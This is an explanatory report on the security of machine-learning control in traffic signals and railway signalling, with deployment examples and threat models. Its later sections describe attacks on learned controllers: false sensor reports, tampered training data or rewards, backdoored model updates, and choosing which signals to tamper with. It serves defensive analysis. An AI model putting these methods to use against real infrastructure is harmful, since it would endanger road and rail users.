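# Security of machine-learning control in road traffic signals and railway signalling

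## How road signals and train routes are controlled, and where machine learning enters

Road traffic signals and railway signalling both keep vehicles that might collide from occupying the same place at the same time, and determine which ones wait. For most of the history of both systems, engineers wrote the rules for these tasks by hand. Machine learning, in which software derives its behaviour from data, now helps to time some road signals, and researchers are developing it to reorder late trains and read trackside signals. The security question is what an attacker could gain by feeding the software false data, tampering with its training or breaking into the computers around it, and how much of that the conventional equipment would still prevent.

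Signal controllers and railway control computers belong to operational technology, meaning computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. Engineers in this field distinguish safety from security. Safety is freedom from unacceptable physical harm, including harm from faults such as a broken wire or a programming error. Security is the protection of a system and its data against deliberate interference. An intruder who lengthens every red light on a main road has breached security, possibly without injuring anyone. Machine learning introduces adversarial examples, which can affect both safety and security. An adversarial example is an input, such as a photograph of a signal or a list of queue lengths, that somebody has deliberately altered, often only slightly, so that a trained model gives a wrong answer.

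### From detector to lamp

Suppose a car stops at a red light on a side street. A detector, typically a wire loop in the road or a camera above it, registers the car, and a detector card in the roadside cabinet passes the detection to the controller. The National Academies' *Signal Timing Manual* (2015), a handbook for American signal engineers, describes the controller as the unit that translates detector inputs into outputs for the lamps, following timing values programmed by an engineer. The controller treats the waiting car as a "call", a request for service. It runs on 12 or 24 volts and the lamps on 120, so its commands go through load switches, relays that direct mains current to each display.

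The controller works in signal phases, which are sets of traffic movements that receive green together because they do not conflict, such as the two straight-ahead flows on the main road. American manuals often use "phase" more narrowly, for the timing unit of a single movement, and let compatible phases run at the same time. Research papers on learned control usually mean the whole set. Traffic engineers can treat movements as non-conflicting even when their paths cross. For example, a driver turning across oncoming traffic may have green at the same time as that traffic but must give way to it.

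After a call from the side street, the main road stays green until its detectors register a long enough gap between vehicles, or until its phase reaches its maximum length with the call still waiting. The main road's signal then turns yellow, then red. During the red clearance that follows, both movements have red for a short period so that the last vehicles can leave the junction. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) has led a study with state and local agencies on how to calculate the yellow and red clearance intervals, because too little time is dangerous and every extra second is one in which hardly anyone moves.

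The side street now has green and keeps it for at least a set time, called the minimum green, because, according to FHWA, a stopped vehicle needs enough time to get going and partly cross the junction before yellow appears. Vehicles that arrive later can extend the phase. If a pedestrian has pressed the button, the controller must also fit in a walk signal and enough clearance time to cross the full width of the road. On a main road with coordinated junctions, a shared clock can force a phase to end early to keep the junctions in step, but according to the National Academies this command cannot override the clearance times.

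A conflict monitor, separate from the controller, checks the voltages going to the lamps. If it detects conflicting greens, relays disconnect the controller and switch the junction to emergency flashing, usually red on every approach. Under the *Traffic Signals Manual* of the Texas transport department (TxDOT), a cabinet in this condition should flash all red and nothing else. American drivers then treat the junction as an all-way stop, which is slow but familiar. Newer models, which the National Academies list as malfunction management units, also respond to a failed red, a faulty clearance interval, two colours at once for the same movement, and wrong voltages from a damaged switch or bad wiring. Neither type checks for queues or delays. The newer units record which lamps were on when the fault occurred and stay in fault mode until they are reset.

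### Who sets the length of the green

Everything so far applies to any method of choosing the timings. Fixed-time control repeats a cycle of set length with set shares of green, and most installations store several plans for different periods of the day. Vehicle-actuated control, the method in the side-street example, varies green time with demand, according to FHWA. It responds to the vehicles present, within minimum and maximum values that a person has entered.

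Conventional adaptive control recalculates the plan itself from live traffic data. The two best-known systems, SCOOT from Britain and SCATS from Sydney, date from around 1980. SCOOT usually has its detectors well upstream of the junction. It forecasts the queue at the stop line and makes small, frequent changes to the green times, the cycle length and the offset between neighbouring junctions. SCATS relies on detectors at the stop line, according to a National Academies survey of adaptive systems, and adjusts timings based on how fully traffic used the last green.

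Max pressure, a newer method that the engineer Pravin Varaiya set out in 2013, is simple enough to work out by hand. For each movement, the controller subtracts the queue on the road ahead from the queue waiting to enter it. It adds up the differences within each phase, giving more weight to movements that can discharge faster, and gives green to the phase with the highest total. If 12 cars are waiting to enter a road that already holds 10, and 6 are waiting to enter an empty road, the differences are 2 and 6. With equal weights, the shorter queue goes first because the road ahead of the longer one is already crowded.

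All of these methods use formulas that people write and others can inspect. Stern and Kiani (2026), in *Cybersecurity of next-generation traffic signal control with CAVs* (connected and automated vehicles), make the usual criticism that such methods rest on fixed assumptions about traffic flow and so adapt poorly when conditions change. They also write that analysts can put bounds on how far the performance of traditional actuated controllers will fall as the input data gets worse, but cannot do this for learned controllers. Their report doesn't demonstrate either point, but the second follows fairly directly from how learned controllers are made.

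### A junction as a learning problem

A learned controller gets its decision rule from training on data or in simulation. According to *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), data essentially determines how a learned component behaves, whereas written instructions determine how classical software behaves. Camera software that recognises vehicles generally learns from labelled examples, which is called supervised learning. Signal timing has no labelled examples of ideal green times, so researchers mostly use reinforcement learning, in which the controller tries actions, receives scores, and gradually learns to favour the actions that bring the highest total score over time.

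In *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026) used deep reinforcement learning (DRL) to train a neural-network signal controller on a simulated four-way junction from Cologne. Their set-up is typical and small enough to describe in full.

The state is what the controller receives before each decision. Eight incoming lanes have signals, and for each lane the controller gets the number of queuing vehicles, q, and the time that the first vehicle in the queue has waited, w. That makes sixteen numbers:

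state = (q1, …, q8, w1, …, w8)

The action is the choice of the next signal phase, out of eight combinations that the designers had already checked for conflicts:

action = one of {1, 2, …, 8}

Each choice lasts ten seconds. If the phase changes, the signal is yellow for three seconds and green for seven; if it stays the same, all ten are green. A controller that switched at every opportunity would lose 30 per cent of the junction's time to yellow. The score already includes this loss, so no separate rule against constant switching is needed.

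The score is called the reward. Let W be the sum of the eight first-in-queue waiting times in seconds, and Q the total number of queuing vehicles. After each ten-second interval,

reward = (W before − W after) / 200 + (Q before − Q after) / 40

The divisors only put seconds and vehicles on a comparable scale. If total waiting time falls from 300 to 240 seconds while the queues grow from 20 to 24 vehicles, the reward is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. A single car on a side street hardly affects Q, but its waiting time grows every second, so the W term eventually leads the controller to give it a green light.

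Training maximises a running total of rewards in which each reward is weighted at 99 per cent of the one before it, so a reward about eleven and a half minutes away has half the weight of an immediate one. This discount is necessary because the waiting time at the end of one interval is also the waiting time at the start of the next. Without the discount, successive rewards would cancel, and the total would depend only on the traffic at the beginning and end of a run. With it, one per cent of the remaining wait and queue stays in the total at every step as a penalty, and training therefore favours keeping both low throughout.

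Stern and Kiani built a variant for four junctions in Hennepin County, Minnesota, where each junction has its own controller that learns independently of the others. Each controller's state is the number of vehicles arriving and departing in each group of lanes. Its reward is the change in the total waiting time of all approaching vehicles, where a vehicle counts as waiting if it is moving slower than 0.1 metres per second. The Minnesota controllers use a deep Q-network, which estimates the long-run reward of each available phase, while the Cologne controller uses proximal policy optimisation, which directly adjusts the probability of choosing each phase.

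Both teams trained their controllers in simulation, since no city would let a controller learn from scratch at a real junction. The Minnesota controllers start by picking a phase at random 95 per cent of the time, and that share falls to 5 per cent over the first 45 simulated minutes. The Cologne controller trained for 100,000 steps of ten seconds each, or about eleven and a half days of simulated traffic.

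Neither reward contains a term for crashes, near misses or pedestrians. Any protection the Cologne controller offers against collisions comes from the list of eight permitted phases and the forced yellow between them, both written by people. An inspector can read an actuated controller's minimum green off a table, but the finished Cologne controller contains no rule that an inspector could read. The part of its network that selects the phase has roughly 5,800 adjustable numbers, based on the layer sizes that Saleh and colleagues give, and the only practical way to find out what it will do with a given set of queues is to run it.

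### From track to train

A train cannot swerve, and at speed it often cannot stop within the distance its driver can see. Railways therefore divide the line into sections and first determine which are empty. The older device for doing this is the track circuit, which sends a small current through the two rails of a section to a relay at the far end. When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the rails and divert the current, so the relay drops and the section registers as occupied. A cut cable or a power failure has the same effect, and a broken rail often does, so most faults stop trains instead of making an occupied section appear empty. An axle counter uses sensors to count the axles entering a section at one end and leaving at the other, and it registers the section as clear only when the numbers match.

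This information goes to the interlocking, the safety system that rejects any route or signal that would conflict with another train movement. When a train approaches a junction where two lines merge, the interlocking gives it a route only if the sections ahead are clear, the points (the movable rails that direct a train from one track to another) are locked in the correct position, and no other train has a route across the same track. The interlocking then holds the route until the train has passed through.

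The train next needs a movement authority, which is permission to proceed as far as a stated place. On many lines a coloured light beside the track conveys it, and the driver has to see and obey the light. Under the European Train Control System, a radio message or a transponder between the rails can deliver the authority to a display in the cab. Train protection equipment backs up the driver. In its full form it continuously compares the train's speed with the braking distance left before the end of the authority, and applies the brakes if the driver has not braked in time. Simpler and older versions give a warning, or intervene only at particular signals.

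Keeping trains on time is the job of the traffic management system, not of this equipment. This railway software decides the order and routes of trains and sends requests to the interlocking. Human signallers supervise it or do the same work themselves. When an express is running six minutes late, the system or a signaller must decide whether the local train should go first at the junction, and a bad decision delays both trains. If the system requests a route for the express while the local is still on the junction, the interlocking withholds the route and the express waits at a red signal.

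*Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (Picard, Chapdelaine and colleagues, 2020), written by a group that included engineers from the French national railway SNCF, describes signalling as having two roles. It permits or forbids movements to protect people, and it regulates trains so that traffic runs efficiently. Railways keep these roles in separate equipment for reasons that long predate machine learning. Whether two trains may occupy the same section is a yes-or-no question whose answer does not change with the timetable, so engineers can write the rules as a fairly small body of fixed logic and check it very thoroughly. Picard and colleagues point out that EN 50128, the European standard for railway software, highly recommends formal proof (mathematical verification) even for the configuration data of the most critical systems. The best order of trains when services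 are disrupted depends on connections, crews, freight contracts and forecasts, and the software that searches for it needs frequent changes. If both functions shared the same code, engineers would have to revisit the safety proof every time they added a dispatching rule.

The separation also makes mistakes by the optimising software more tolerable, because the safety equipment refuses its worst requests. But the safety equipment also determines how much capacity the traffic management system can allocate. Trains must keep a minimum interval, called the headway, and Picard and colleagues note that long headways leave track empty that could have carried passengers.

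Road junctions have a looser version of this arrangement. An interlocking checks a movement before permitting it, whereas a conflict monitor compares lamp outputs after the controller has switched them and intervenes if it finds a fault. The monitor is a second line of defence because the controller has its own rules against conflicting phases, but those rules are often in the same box as the timing logic. Roads also have no equivalent of train protection, so the signal system cannot brake a car that runs a red light.

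### Places for a learned component

Machine learning could in principle take over almost any link in either chain. The damage a wrong output can do depends heavily on which link produces it and what conventional equipment comes after that link.

| Place | Road | Railway | Conventional equipment that comes after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Camera software counts the vehicles in each lane | Camera software reads the colour of a lineside signal | Road: the controller's timing limits and the conflict monitor. Railway: train protection, if the line and the train have it |
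| Prediction | Forecast of arrivals at a junction | Forecast of delays and arrival times | Road: as above. Railway: interlocking and train protection |
| Timing or routing | Choice of the next phase or the length of the green | Order and routes of trains after a disruption | Road: as above. Railway: interlocking and train protection |
| Driving | An automated car responds to the lights | Software controls the speed and braking of a train | Road: none in the signal system. Railway: train protection |
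| The safety function itself | A learned substitute for the conflict monitor or for the controller's conflict rules | A learned substitute for the interlocking or for train protection | None, unless the designers add an independent check |

The reinforcement-learning controllers from Cologne and Minnesota belong in the third row. A city could have such software send phase requests to an ordinary controller, which would still time the minimum greens and clearances. It could also let the software control the lamps more directly, with fewer checks to stop a bad decision from affecting the lights.

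Signal reading is harder to classify than the table suggests. Picard and colleagues studied a system that receives a camera image and a box marking the signal, and must return the signal's state, a task that train drivers now perform. This is nominally sensing, but on a line where only the coloured light conveys the movement authority, software that mistakes red for green sends the train past the end of its authority, and without train protection nothing on board will stop it. The system would have to work in bad weather and with damaged or partly hidden signals, and its designers provided two redundant channels for safety.

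## Where learned control is in service and how much it may decide

American road agencies now use software described as AI at thousands of traffic signals. The best-documented deployments mostly use machine learning to analyse location data from phones and cars, or probably to recognise road users on camera. No agency describes a controller that learned by trial and error to choose the next phase, as the Cologne and Minnesota controllers did.

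The software also differs in how much it may decide. Some of it advises an engineer, who decides whether to change the timing plan. Some adjusts the timing of a running signal within limits, for instance by holding a green for two more seconds. The software with the most authority chooses the next phase or plan in real time. A bad choice of phase reaches the lamps within seconds, whereas an engineer may not act on bad advice for a week.

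| Deployment | Authority | What "AI" refers to | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Green Light, in Seattle, Manchester, Boston and other cities | Advises engineers | A model of each junction, built from Google Maps data, and proposed timing changes | 70 junctions in Google's own assessment |
| North Carolina | Advises engineers | Cleaning and analysis of vehicle location data | 2,500 signals |
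| Tucson, Arizona | Adjusts timing | Prediction of traffic; type of model not stated | 92 junctions |
| Maricopa County, Arizona | Adjusts timing | Camera data and an "AI optimization model" | One junction evaluated |
| Highway 68, California | Adjusts timing | The local press uses the term; the state says "adaptive" | Nine signals |
| Hayward, California | Adjusts timing | The city says "adaptive", not AI | Two corridors |
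| San Anselmo, California | Chooses live among permitted plans | Tracking of road users, followed by simulation | One junction at first |

The middle group is the least certain because public descriptions of those systems mention timings that change with traffic but seldom give the limits on the changes.

### How many signals adapt at all

The nearest official statistic covers all adaptive control, including older systems such as SCOOT and SCATS. The Federal Highway Administration's *Adaptive Signal Control Technology* puts it at less than 1 per cent of existing American signals, but the page was last modified in 2017 and some of its evidence dates from 2007. In Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?*, Aleksandar Stevanovic, who studies traffic control at the University of Pittsburgh, gives a more recent estimate of 4 to 5 per cent. The University of Michigan puts the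 national total at roughly 320,000 signals, which would make 13,000 to 16,000 of them adaptive. A learned controller that set timings in real time would count as adaptive, so this estimate is also a rough upper limit on the number of such controllers.

Federal survey figures look much higher because they count agencies rather than junctions. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *ITS Technologies at Signalized Intersections* (2025), on intelligent transportation systems (ITS), reports that among agencies with signals, 36 per cent of state highway districts and 21 per cent of local agencies used adaptive control in 2023. But 86 per cent of the districts using it had it at fewer than a quarter of their junctions. Eleven per cent of the local agencies using it had it at all their junctions, though in a small town that may mean only a handful.

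Cameras are far more common. *Intelligent Transportation Systems Deployment Tracking Survey* (Aaron, Lynch and colleagues, 2024), the full report on the same survey, found video detection in 78 per cent of the state districts with signals. The survey did not separate learned image recognition from older methods that detect changes in a marked patch of the picture. Even so, a learned component in an ordinary signal cabinet is more likely to process camera images than to choose the phase.

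### Advice to engineers

Google began its Green Light pilot in Seattle and a dozen other cities in 2023. According to Scientific American, the company collects anonymised driving tracks from Google Maps. A model infers a junction where cars repeatedly slow down and stop, and calculates how its lights are timed. Machine learning then identifies possible changes, such as moving a few seconds of red from one approach to another or shortening the whole cycle, and city engineers decide whether to make them.

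Cities have overruled some of Green Light's recommendations. Seattle reversed one recommended change because it brought no net benefit. Engineers in Manchester often ignored the advice because they had deliberately set many lights to favour buses or to discourage drivers from cutting through residential areas. Green Light aims only to reduce stops by private vehicles, and Google picked test junctions without complications such as bus lanes, trolley cars or busy pedestrian crossings. Boston's Traffic Management Center implements the recommendations itself, and the city reports that delay fell by an average of 13.5 per cent during the second phase of its pilot.

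North Carolina has the largest deployment in the table, but the signals are "not being used for real-time traffic management", according to Smart Cities Dive's *North Carolina installs 2,500 AI-based traffic signals*. Despite the article's title, the state bought software from Flow Labs and needed no new hardware. According to StateScoop's *North Carolina deploys AI-powered traffic signal management software to 2,500 intersections*, the machine learning processes location data from connected vehicles, finds anomalies and removes bad records. Engineers can then see how long vehicles wait and how far queues extend. The software can also use traffic cameras, but the state told StateScoop that it does not use that feature.

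North Carolina's transport department describes a more limited use than its supplier does. In the National Academies' *Automated Traffic Signal Performance Measures* (2026), whose case studies the agencies checked, the department says it uses such data mainly to decide which roads need retiming and to check the results. It still develops full timing plans with widely available signal timing software. Only about 1,000 of the state's signals were connected to the central system and could record detailed controller data, so live control of all 2,500 would hardly have been possible. Oakland County, Michigan, has used vehicle data in much the same way. University of Michigan researchers scanned more than 1,400 junctions there to find the 30 to 40 that would gain most from new timings.

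Even software that only gives advice has some control, because it determines which junctions an engineer looks at. An engineer responsible for hundreds of signals can't examine all of them every month, so if the software ranks a badly timed junction as healthy, nobody may visit it until drivers complain.

### Control of running signals

Live control can be narrow, as it is in Tucson, which began installing its current systems at the end of 2021. In KGUN 9's *AI on the road*, Francisco Levya, a systems engineer for the city, says that when a group of vehicles approaches a green light, the system detects the end of the group and extends the green by one, two or three seconds so that the last vehicles get through. This is close to what an actuated controller does when a late arrival crosses a detector, although the newer systems also monitor the wider traffic pattern for changes.

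The city uses products from two companies, NoTraffic and InSync, and KGUN 9 calls both of them AI. The Federal Highway Administration's 2017 page listed InSync next to SCOOT and SCATS as a system that combines optimisation across the network with optimisation at each junction, and did not mention AI. *Tucson cuts congestion by 46 percent with AI* (Andrews, 2025) cites a statement by NVIDIA, the chip company whose software NoTraffic's product uses, that the product "predicts road scenarios". The prediction model may well be learned, but neither article identifies the rule that turns the prediction into a green light.

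NoTraffic has wider authority in Cities Today's account of a pilot in Phoenix, where the system works out the best service for the junction and changes the lights autonomously. Phoenix may have configured it more permissively than Tucson, or the two articles may describe the same function differently. An attacker, or an engineer trying to stop one, would need to know the settings at the particular junction, which the product name does not reveal.

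Caltrans, California's state transport department, switched on nine signals along Highway 68 in May 2026 for a five-year pilot of adaptive control. Its announcement, *Highway 68 Corridor to Move to Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026), describes months of field testing and calibration to help build the system's model, but does not use the term AI. Monterey County Now called the same signals "AI-driven". The announcement does not establish whether the system learns, because adaptive systems have long used models, including ones whose equations people wrote and then calibrated with local measurements. It is similarly unclear whether Hayward's signals learn. The City of Hayward's *Smart tech improving traffic flow on Tennyson Road, Winton Avenue/D Street* (2026) describes signals that adjust in real time on two corridors, the first since May 2025 and the second since November 2025, but does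 not mention AI.

Bus priority systems have a more limited form of the same authority. *City of San José Announces 20% Faster Bus Trips Citywide Using AI* (Office of Mayor Matt Mahan, 2026) reports that San José extended its system to every bus route in the city. The software uses live traffic data to prioritise green lights for buses, so its influence on a signal depends on whether a bus is coming.

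The Maricopa County pilot, in which cameras feed an optimisation model that adjusts signal timing to current traffic, has the clearest cost figures. *The Capital Cost of an AI-Driven Adaptive Signal Control* (U.S. Department of Transportation) gives the vendor's estimate as $115,810 per junction for equipment and installation, plus $10,050 a year to run. The 170 junctions in the county-wide projection would therefore cost about $19.7 million initially and $1.7 million a year. The projected benefits are based on one week at one junction. The county had also taken part in an earlier pilot along Bell Road, which the U.S. Department of Transportation (2021) described only as "adaptive signal control technology".

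Of the systems in live use, the one in San Anselmo, a town north of San Francisco, has the most clearly described authority. It controls The Hub, a busy junction where three boulevards meet. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026) describes how it works. The system detects cars, buses, bicycles and pedestrians and places them on a three-dimensional map. It uses their positions and speeds to simulate the traffic up to ten times a second, and selects the most effective timing from a set of allowable signal plans.

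A program can do all of this without a learned policy, using a fast but ordinary search that simulates each permitted plan and picks the best. The learned part is probably the recognition of road users. If so, an engineer could in principle replay a decision and see what the simulation had predicted for each plan, which the Cologne network does not allow. The choice would still be wrong if the cameras had reported a queue on the wrong approach.

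According to Governing, the town paid about $30,000 to install the system ($5,000 for the controller and $25,000 for new cameras). That is roughly a quarter of the Maricopa County estimate, although the two prices may not cover the same equipment. The town has a $250,000 grant to extend the technology to all 12 of its signals, and the controllers will then be able to communicate with one another.

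### Railways

Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026) write in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that the railway industry currently applies AI only to functions that are not safety-critical, because its standards and regulations are so strict. All of them work at Alstom, which makes trains and signalling equipment. One of their examples is a neural network that helps maintenance staff anticipate faults in track circuits and in the machines that move points. Staff can question a false alarm from such a system before anyone acts on it.

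Their reason is partly numerical. Railway engineers grade safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. The Copenhagen Metro's interlocking is at level 4, which requires less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, or about 11,000 years. The Alstom engineers put the typical accuracy target for an AI model at 80 to 99 per cent. The two measures are not directly comparable, since many wrong answers are harmless, but a model that made one decision an hour with 99 per cent accuracy would still be wrong about every four days.

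The statement about current use comes from one manufacturer, not from a survey of railways. It is still fairly credible, because the manufacturer argues in the paper for wider use of AI and has no obvious reason to understate current use.

A ban on safety-critical uses would still leave room for learned software in train dispatching, where the interlocking can refuse an unsafe request. *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* (Castagna, Zahlner and colleagues, 2026), co-written by staff of the Swiss Federal Railways (SBB), reports that railways widely use mathematical optimisation but that most dispatching still relies on human expertise. Specialists in operations centres watch the traffic, often with each responsible for one area, and have little time to react when a train breaks down. The number of possible solutions grows very quickly with the number of trains. Ten trains arriving on separate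 tracks could in principle cross one junction in more than 3.6 million orders, even without considering alternative routes. Castagna and colleagues tested their learned dispatcher only in a simulator.

### What the agencies measured

Almost every deployment record gives a figure for delay or speed. The federal entry on San Anselmo reports a 30 per cent cut in time spent at The Hub. In Hayward, the average westbound speed on Tennyson Road in the morning rose from 16 to 22 miles per hour. NoTraffic claims cuts in rush-hour delay of up to 46 per cent in Tucson.

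A large improvement can also mean that the old timings were poor. Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, told Scientific American that his own tool had cut time at junctions in Birmingham, Michigan, by up to 20 per cent and stops by up to 30 per cent. He put little weight on either number because the town had been running fixed timings based on old traffic counts. Most of the junctions in Google's assessment also lacked adaptive control, so the results cannot show whether Green Light does better than an adaptive system.

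The early results from Highway 68 are more informative because they include the effect on other drivers. Monterey County Now reported on 27 May 2026, about three weeks after the start, that morning journeys towards Monterey were more than four minutes shorter and average speed had risen from 19.5 to 21.6 miles per hour, but traffic on the side streets was waiting longer. The county transport agency's engineer called the findings preliminary, and the agency plans to evaluate again in the autumn, when schools are back in session.

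Security gets much less attention. The Caltrans release, Hayward's article and the federal entries on San Anselmo and Maricopa County do not mention it. The National Academies case studies include a few interview remarks about it. North Carolina reported no major security incident, but expired security certificates had occasionally cut off access to its central signal system. The department recognised that it needed better written procedures for certificates and remote connections, both of which were new to staff with a background in signal timing. Maryland recalled that third-party cellular modems had exposed earlier adaptive systems to potential vulnerabilities. It worried less about its current analytics service because the vendor hosts the data, which leaves much of the security work to the vendor. Neither state described a test in which somebody tried to break in or fed the software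 false traffic data.

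## What an attacker could change, and what fixed safety devices still prevent

Most ways to attack a signal system predate machine learning. Conventional junctions and railways depend on sensors, communication links, control-room computers and software updates, and an attacker could interfere with any of them. A learned controller adds three targets: the data it trained on, the reward it trained to maximise, and the file that holds the finished model.

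### Points of entry

| Point of entry | What an attacker could change | Does it exist without machine learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Vehicle counts and queue lengths; reported positions of trains | Yes, wherever timing or dispatching responds to measurements |
| Vehicle messages | The position and speed that a car reports by radio | Yes, since conventional software can use the same messages |
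| Training data | The recorded or simulated traffic from which a model learns | New, although engineers also calculate conventional plans from recorded traffic |
| Reward | The score that defines good performance | New; the nearest equivalent is a target or weighting that an engineer enters |
| Model updates | The trained model in service | Partly; software updates are old, but hidden behaviour is harder to find in a model |
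| Supplier's cloud platform | Data, advice or commands for many sites at once | Yes, with any remotely hosted service |
| Operator's screen | The picture or advice on which a person acts | Yes |

Sensors are exposed because they must be outdoors near traffic, while most controllers communicate over an agency's private wired network. In *On the Cybersecurity of Traffic Signal Control System With Connected Vehicles*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2022) consider wire loops fairly low-risk because they do not transmit by radio. Newer detectors that pick up Bluetooth or Wi-Fi signals are easier to reach.

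For signals that use data from connected vehicles, Feng and colleagues regard false vehicle messages as the most realistic threat. A road agency can protect its own cabinets, but it has no control over a car whose owner is the attacker. Cryptographic signatures confirm that a message came from a registered device, but that device can still report a false speed. At the time of writing, Feng and colleagues knew of no real attack on such a system, largely because the systems were still under development.

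False messages affect the signals mainly while the attacker keeps sending them, but the damage from tampered training data stays in the model after the attacker has gone. Conventional timing is vulnerable to a partly similar attack. *Vulnerability of Fixed-Time Control of Signalized Intersections to Cyber-Tampering* (Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues, 2016) analysed fixed-time plans calculated from traffic measurements that an attacker had altered. A fixed-time plan ignores live data, so false counts can't disturb it while it runs, but it will be wrong from the first day if it was calculated from false counts. An engineer can read the plan, unlike the Cologne network, and may notice that a busy road has only 15 seconds of green.

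An attacker who can edit the reward can change what the controller optimises. If the Cologne reward left out the queues and waiting times on one approach, training would produce a controller that scored well and neglected that road. Saleh and colleagues froze their controller after training, so nothing in service could alter it. A controller that kept learning at a real junction would probably have to calculate both its state and its reward from the same sensors. One false count could then cause a bad decision and also reinforce it.

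A model update could carry a backdoor, which is behaviour that is hidden in the model during training and appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Conventional software updates can contain hidden instructions too, but a reviewer can search the code for them. In a neural network, the behaviour would be spread over thousands of numbers, and tests could easily miss it unless they happened to include the trigger.

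An attacker who broke into a supplier's cloud platform could send bad timings to several cities at once if the platform adjusts running signals. The break-in would do less harm where the platform only advises engineers, as in North Carolina. Falsifying what an operator sees on screen is a slower way to attack because a person still has to act, though a signaller who sees a false delay estimate may well hold the wrong train.

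Attackers may not need any of the new routes. In *Mitigation of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities for Traffic Control Infrastructure*, Kourtellis, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested six controller models from six manufacturers for Florida's transport department and found 20 vulnerabilities. An earlier Florida project had tested seven controllers, and some of the weaknesses it found allowed full control of the device. The types of weakness it listed include weak login checks and out-of-date software, which have nothing to do with machine learning. Kourtellis and colleagues reported their findings to the manufacturers. When they wrote, one manufacturer had released a corrected version and three more releases were due.

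### Defining the attacker

Calling a controller vulnerable means little unless the attacker is also described. Feng and colleagues describe attackers by their goal, budget and knowledge. Access should be a separate attribute, because a person may know nothing about how a controller works and still be able to feed it data. Saleh and colleagues describe their attacker as "weak in knowledge, not in access".

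An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker fully knows the control method and its settings, to black-box, where the attacker can only observe the system from outside. Many studies assume white-box knowledge because it gives an upper limit on the damage and helps agencies find their worst weaknesses. Real attackers usually know less, but the gap is smaller with connected vehicles because cars and signals broadcast their messages, so anyone in range can receive the controller's inputs and outputs.

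An attacker with direct access can change the signal timings themselves, while one with indirect access can change only the data, which causes the controller to compute bad timings. Ghafouri and colleagues analyse an attacker with indirect access.

The budget limits how many signals, sensors, or cars an attacker can tamper with at once, or how many fake vehicles they can add per lane. Damage generally grows with the budget, but only up to a point. Feng and colleagues cite a simulation in which total travel time almost stopped rising once the attacker controlled about 20 signals, because the network was already jammed.

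Goals vary with the kind of attacker. Kourtellis and colleagues list criminal groups, foreign services, hackers, insiders and terrorists. Criminals may want money, some hackers want to boast, and a foreign service may prefer to keep hidden access for later use. Insiders already have access that others would have to gain. Feng and colleagues add drivers who want to shorten a journey or escape the police. Such a driver needs only a few green lights, so the disruption would probably be local and brief. Congesting a district requires a larger or longer attack, which the operator has more opportunity to notice.

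### A junction worked by hand

The following junction is an illustration, not a real site. Approaches A and B each receive 0.15 vehicles a second, or 540 an hour. During green, a queue discharges at the saturation flow, the highest rate at which vehicles can cross the stop line, which is 0.5 vehicles a second here. The signals repeat a 90-second cycle that contains 80 seconds of green. A written formula divides the green in proportion to the demand that each approach reports. The capacity of an approach is then

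capacity = saturation flow × green time / cycle time

With accurate reports, each approach gets 40 seconds of green, and its capacity is 0.5 × 40 / 90 = 0.222 vehicles a second, well above the 0.15 that arrive. If an attacker triples the demand reported for approach A, from 0.15 to 0.45, the formula gives A three quarters of the green and leaves B only 20 seconds.

| Reports | Green for B | Capacity of B (vehicles a second) | Queue on B |
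|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 40 seconds | 0.222 | Clears |
| A's demand tripled | 20 seconds | 0.111 | Grows by about 140 vehicles an hour |
| A's demand tripled, with a 30-second minimum green | 30 seconds | 0.167 | Clears, but drivers wait longer |

This junction is vulnerable because it divides green time according to reports that nobody checks. It uses no machine learning, but a learned controller that relied on the same reports could have the same weakness. Engineers would have to run such a controller to find out.

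Approach B needs 27 seconds of green per cycle to serve its traffic. An attacker who reported slightly less than twice A's true demand would therefore lengthen the waits on B without starting a permanent queue. In heavier traffic, a smaller overstatement would make the queue on B grow. If 0.2 vehicles a second arrived on each approach, B would need 36 seconds of green, and overstating A's demand by about a quarter would be enough.

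The minimum green works because it does not depend on reported demand. Even in this example, though, it raises the average wait on B from about 20 seconds to 29 if cars arrive at an even rate. It also protects B only at the traffic level it was set for, and at 0.2 arrivals a second, 30 seconds would be too short. Ordinary minimum greens are often well below 30 seconds, so one might not have helped here.

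Ghafouri and colleagues apply the same test to whole networks. They call a movement unstable if its service rate is lower than the flow of vehicles wanting to make it. Their attacker chooses a limited number of sensors to compromise and pursues one of three aims: the most congestion overall, the most congestion on chosen lanes, or a target level of congestion with the smallest possible change to the data. In an example with two junctions and sixteen movements, compromising four sensors cut total service by up to 35 per cent.

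An expert named Waterson argues in Intertraffic's *Are your systems safe* that false sensor data would have limited impact, because real sensors fail often and control software already identifies and ignores anomalous readings. This argument is reasonable for crude attacks but weaker for the false reading in the illustration. A check for impossible values would accept 0.45 vehicles a second because it is below the saturation flow. Comparing that figure with the 0.15 vehicles a second that actually leave approach A would expose it. Ghafouri and colleagues include a similar check in their analysis by requiring the flows into and out of each road between junctions to match. Their attacker still succeeds, but has to choose false values that agree with one another.

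### Finding the signals that matter most

An attacker with direct access has a different problem, which is to decide which signals to alter. Laszka, Potteiger and colleagues (2016), in *Vulnerability of Transportation Networks to Traffic-Signal Tampering*, treat it as an optimisation. The attacker may reconfigure a fixed number of signals and wants the greatest total travel time for all vehicles. If T is the normal total and T′ the total under the worst attack within the budget, then

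vulnerability = (T′ − T) / T

A vulnerability of 0.5 means that journeys take 50 per cent longer in total.

Finding the worst attack exactly is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for every large network. The number of possible combinations grows too fast, and the effect of one signal depends on the settings of the others. Laszka and colleagues therefore used a greedy search. It tests each signal in turn in a traffic model with all the green given to one approach, keeps the change that adds the most travel time, and repeats until it has used up the budget.

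The shortcut worked almost as well as trying every combination: the average gap stayed below 3.4 per cent on several hundred random networks that imitated American and European street layouts. Laszka and colleagues then simulated the roads around Vanderbilt University in Nashville, with five major junctions as possible targets. Tampering with three of them increased average travel time by 51 per cent at midday and 92 per cent in the morning.

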